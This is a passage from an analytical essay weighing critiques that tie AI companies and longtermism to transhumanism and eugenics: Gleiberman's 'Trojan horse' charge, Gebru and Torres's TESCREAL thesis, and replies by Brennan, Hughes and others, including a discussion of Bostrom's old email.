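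Others see these promises as salesmanship. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's 2023 statement to an imagined one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* discusses superintelligence but asks for minimal extra regulation of AI that is about as capable as today's. Koetsier's *Surviving SuperIntelligence* mentions the cynical view that another OpenAI paper, which proposed ways to share the wealth from AI, was meant to manage the company's image.

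The futures these leaders describe also tend to feature their own products. Zuckerberg's includes glasses like those Meta sells, Musk's includes rockets and brain implants, and Altman's includes the interfaces that Merge Labs hopes to build. This could equally be advertising or sincere belief. Musk, for example, founded his rocket company because he wanted people to live on Mars.

Both explanations can be true, because someone may sincerely expect a strange future and still choose how to describe it to customers. Amodei says he avoids a tone most people find off-putting. Altman's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In 2017 he wrote about designing our descendants, and in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". He may have changed his mind, but he also had a strong commercial reason to reassure the millions of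 people who by then feared for their jobs.

Promises that cost the companies or their leaders money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. In 2023 OpenAI said its cap on investors' returns helped protect against the temptation to take dangerous risks for profit, but it gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Amodei supports higher taxes on the very rich, and he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 2026, so it is too early to know whether the founders will keep their pledge.

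## Is longtermism transhumanism under another name? The critics' case and the replies

Critics have questioned the sincerity of both longtermist philosophers and company founders. In 2023 Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, argued that transhumanists had deliberately recast their aims, first as charity and then as safety. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that longtermism is one of seven connected ideologies that descend from eugenics and drive the race to build AGI. Either claim could be true without the other, because Gleiberman's is about what people intended and Gebru and Torres's is about the origins and influence of the ideologies.

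### The Trojan horse

Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". On her account, around 2000, transhumanists who wanted respectability stopped talking about personal liberation and presented their technologies as a way to help everyone. Some promised to save lives with new technology, while others promised to protect humanity from it. She thinks the second promise worked better, and that effective altruists then adopted it and named it longtermism.

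She compares talk of safety to inoculation. Someone who admits a project's dangers early is harder to accuse of naive optimism later, and the warnings make the technology seem both important and inevitable. The people giving the warnings still want the technology. Bostrom, for example, told a newspaper in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence.

Some of her best evidence comes from old fundraising appeals. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, compared the healthy years people would gain from food aid and from a cure for ageing, and concluded that most of the effort should go to the cure. Giving What We Can started three years later, so transhumanists were using the effective altruists' style of argument before effective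 altruism had a name. But both appeals openly named the technology they were raising money for.

Gleiberman also relies on what she calls an important strategy document by James Hughes, who sat on the World Transhumanist Association's executive committee. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) surveyed the movement's libertarian, liberal, neo-Nazi and left-wing forms. He thought the libertarians could not answer public worries about fairness and safety, and he wanted a democratic transhumanism with a better chance of "attracting a mass following". He wrote more bluntly in *Why democratic transhumanism*, a message to the Extropians' list, that transhumanists could "reassure the public" by explaining how governments could regulate the technologies.

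These texts show a strategic motive, but they are weak evidence of disguise. Hughes wanted people to defend transhumanism under its own name. He announced his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism* openly on the list, and wrote in it that the change would help to attract "a larger, broader audience". He also had reasons unrelated to image. He thought anarcho-capitalism was bad social science because markets need the rule of law, and gave Russia in the 1990s as an example. Not everyone agreed on a plan, either. Yudkowsky publicly attacked an early version of the essay in January 2002, and in a poll that winter 56% of respondents on the list still called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

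Transhumanists worried about extinction before Hughes gave his advice. The association's founding declaration, published in 1999, warned both that technophobia could deprive people of technology's benefits and that a war or accident involving powerful new technology could wipe out intelligent life. Hughes lists Bostrom, Sandberg and Pearce among the people who influenced the declaration most.

Gleiberman's evidence about money is a set of grants from Open Philanthropy, including $30 million for OpenAI, $8.3 million for research on ageing and almost $3 million for a brain-mapping group. She offers them as examples of ordinary technological research funded in the name of safety. This is a fair criticism of the OpenAI grant, since the company went on to speed up the race that its safety-minded donors feared. But the web addresses in her reference list show that the foundation classed the brain-mapping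 grant and the first two ageing grants as "scientific research", not as safety work. Many people who have never heard of transhumanism also want research on ageing and the brain.

Gleiberman is more persuasive about how effective altruists recruit. Their introductory material stresses malaria nets, and people who become more involved hear more about AI and the far future. She concludes that poverty was "merely a stepping stone". However, her evidence for what more involved members hear comes from public web pages by 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar bodies. Toby Ord is the founder who best fits her suspicion, because he was working for Bostrom when he started Giving What We Can. But he had also pledged to give away most of his future income, which suggests that his concern about poverty was sincere.

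### Seven ideologies in one bundle

Gebru and Torres group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians put the intelligence explosion at the centre of transhumanism. Modern cosmists, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists belong to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think better.

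Torres promoted longtermism for about a decade before publicly turning against it in 2019, as Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* recounts. In *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that the acronym began as shorthand, because mentioning Bostrom or certain other people meant listing their ties to nearly all of these movements.

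According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| The bundle descends from eugenics | Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism | One line of descent among several |
| The seven form one community | The same people, conferences and offices | Close ties, but not that each member holds all seven views |
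| Members expect paradise or doom from AGI | The writings of leading figures | Shared premises, from which people draw opposite advice |
| Eugenicists' prejudices survive | Offensive remarks, praise for Charles Murray's work, a preoccupation with IQ | Prejudice among some members, but not how common it is compared with other groups |
| The ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI | Founders' statements and early donations | Influence on how some companies began |

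The last claim matters most for AI. Gebru describes a cycle in which people fear AGI in someone else's hands and respond by starting their own company. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. She adds that most of Anthropic's money had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. This is good evidence that beliefs about AGI helped create these companies. Those beliefs explain less about why the race to build AGI continues, because an investor such as Microsoft can invest for profit alone.

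Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, while acknowledging that many people who work on it do not hold these views. This makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, since an engineer who has never heard of longtermism is not evidence against it.

They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and should not do, so engineers should build systems with well-defined tasks instead. This argument doesn't depend on what the first people to pursue AGI thought of eugenics.

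### State eugenics and parents' choices

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and tried to stop the "unfit" from having any. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Torres counts transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", in which individuals make the choices.

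Transhumanism does descend partly from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. But transhumanism has other sources too. Bostrom traces it to the rational humanism of Bacon, Locke and Kant, and the essay *Cosmos-politanism* finds socialist as well as liberal forms from the interwar period onwards, including Marxist plans for a world state. The socialist branch also has links to eugenics. Hughes counts the Oneida community, a nineteenth-century American commune that arranged its members' breeding, as one of its forerunners.

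Under state eugenics, officials decide who may have children, use force and aim to change a population, whereas parents who choose for themselves decide about their own child and can refuse. The moral difference is large because coercion was central to the worst crimes of the first wave of eugenics. Torres replies that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. This could happen even without official orders. If universities admit the top tenth of applicants and most parents select embryos for intelligence, parents who decline will harm their own child's chances of admission.

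The World Transhumanist Association conceded in its FAQ that wealthy families might become smarter through enhancement, and then richer still. It suggested that a society could respond with taxes and free enhancement. Free enhancement would reduce the inequality, but it would also increase the pressure on parents to use it. Either officials or parents would still have to judge which traits make a life better, and many disabled people object to such judgments.

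Transhumanists faced the older kind of eugenics in 2000, when Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. The site's author wanted a state to breed a superior species by force. Most members of the ring abhorred his Nazism, but they disagreed about whether to expel him, and the ring's owner shut it down rather than decide. In February 2002 the association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. Gebru and Torres could reasonably cite the ring's hesitation as support for their criticism, and transhumanists could reasonably cite the vote in reply.

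### Bostrom's email

In the mid-1990s, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' email list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur (Gault and Pearson, 2023, *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*). He published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive.

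In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom says he apologised at the time, within 24 hours. He "completely" repudiates the email and says it did not represent his views even then. He attributes some differences in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, and leaves it to others to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He rejects eugenics in the usual sense of the term, but favours giving parents wide choice, including over some enhancements.

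Oxford's philosophy faculty said it rejected the email's views and language, according to the student newspaper Cherwell. Cherwell also quoted a complaint that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. That August, university investigators concluded that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

The email supports Gebru and Torres's claim that racist ideas circulated among the people who shaped longtermism. Gault and Pearson add that in a 2002 paper Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the existential risks. This was a common fear among the first eugenicists. In the same paper, though, Bostrom noted that intelligence scores had been rising and thought that genetic engineering would make the problem irrelevant.

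But the longtermist argument has no premise about race or intelligence. Greaves and MacAskill count future lives equally, whoever lives them. The email is more relevant when people rely on Bostrom's personal judgment, for example about which futures are desirable, because readers can't check such judgments as easily as a calculation.

### Does the label explain anything?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan grants that the label has one good use, which is to help outsiders follow the argument over AI by naming the assumptions both sides share. Just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, an outsider would notice how much Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, shares with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay will cause deaths. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will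 soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread across the stars.

Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The futurist David Wood similarly compares the label to a national stereotype in *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine.

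Brennan also thinks that Torres's real disagreement with longtermists is factual, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change whatever their philosophy. This is right when the choice is between two extinction risks. But Gebru wants attention for harms that will not cause extinction, such as false arrests caused by facial recognition, and philosophy matters a great deal when weighing those harms against extinction risks. A one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths if only living people count, and to a hundred billion expected lost lives if one adds the 10¹⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

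Finally, Brennan accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, quoting a call to "slow down or completely halt" innovation. He asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care. This objection is a serious problem for Torres's alternative, but it doesn't apply to Gebru, who builds technology and wants more narrowly designed systems.

Hughes, whose essay had supplied some of Gleiberman's evidence, answered the critics with the researcher Eli Sennesh. They compare the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory, in which critics link people and institutions until a hidden network seems to explain events. They argue that each of the seven philosophies also has a progressive wing, and that the left needs its own futurism. They were still disputing the acronym in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

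The comparison is unfair in one respect to Gebru and Torres, who don't claim that anyone made a secret plan. People can share ideas, friends and donors without conspiring. The charge fits Gleiberman better, because the Trojan horse metaphor implies deliberate concealment.

Longtermists' own arguments answer the charge better than any reply to the acronym. Much of the case for longtermism holds without space settlement and digital minds, as Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate showed, and it should not if longtermism were only transhumanism.

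Torres replies that long-term thinking is not the same as longtermism. People can care about climate change and nuclear waste for the sake of future generations without accepting a duty to settle space and create as many people as possible. That is true, but MacAskill's milder definition does not require such a duty either, so Torres's objection is strongest against people who combine longtermism with the total view and hopes of space settlement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists want "more or less identical" futures. This is fair to Ord and Bostrom, but less fair to someone who only wants to prevent pandemics.

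Other scholars criticise the same circles without basing their case on eugenics. The article *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* examines "up wing" thinking, a term that goes back to the futurist FM-2030, who wanted a politics beyond left and right. According to the article, up-wingers treat technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes and now have great influence in large technology companies and the American government.

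### When an idea's origin counts against it

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton, who founded eugenics, developed the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity. Medical researchers still use correlation because anyone can check that the mathematics works. Similarly, if a longtermist argument has true premises and valid steps, its conclusion is true no matter where the argument came from.

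Origins do matter when people have to take a claim on trust. Suppose that each of ten experts is twice as likely to warn of an AI catastrophe if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, their warnings together multiply the odds of real danger by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the first, the warnings only double the odds. So if critics show that longtermists, rationalists and transhumanists learned from one another, the agreement among these groups counts for less as evidence. This is a problem for strong longtermism, because its case for AI safety depends on estimates that nobody can check.

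The origins of a belief can also undermine it, if whatever caused the belief would have done so whether or not it was true. Brennan jokes that people who did not read science fiction obsessively at 16 should have more say about the future. If someone finds galactic civilisation attractive only because of those novels, the attraction is poor evidence that such a future would be good, but this does not show that the belief is false.

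*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of secular religion to theological and ideological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. If ancestry alone refuted longtermism, it would refute this criticism too. Torres gives three reasons for leaving longtermism: reading scholars who were not white men, finding its population ethics weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that became violent. The second bears most directly on whether longtermism is true.

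To support her charge of concealment, Gleiberman would need different evidence, showing that people kept their old aims and misled others about them.

| Kind of evidence | Would suggest concealment | Would suggest a change of mind | What people actually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Private support for an aim they deny in public | The same doubts in private and in public | Bostrom told a newspaper that he still wanted machine intelligence |
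| Old writings | Removing them without explanation | Keeping them available and explaining the change | Bostrom wished the list's archive forgotten, but said others had developed its good ideas |
| Practical advice | Giving the same advice for a new reason | Giving new advice | Yudkowsky went from hurrying towards superintelligence to wanting a ban |
| Work and money | Continuing the old project under a new name | Ending the old project | The Future of Humanity Institute moved from enhancement to risk |

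This record does not prove that these writers hid their views. Yudkowsky's change of mind was too large and too public to be a disguise, and Bostrom neither gave up his hopes nor hid them. MacAskill's popular book does not fit either description very well, because he kept his belief that digital minds matter but left most of it out of a work for general readers.

Such selective emphasis is common and often harmless. An official who funds pandemic preparedness gets the same protection whether or not the adviser who recommended it hopes to become posthuman. But an official who also adopts Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk accepts that a safe and happy world would be a catastrophe if its people could never enhance themselves. The adviser should explain this before the official adopts the definition.
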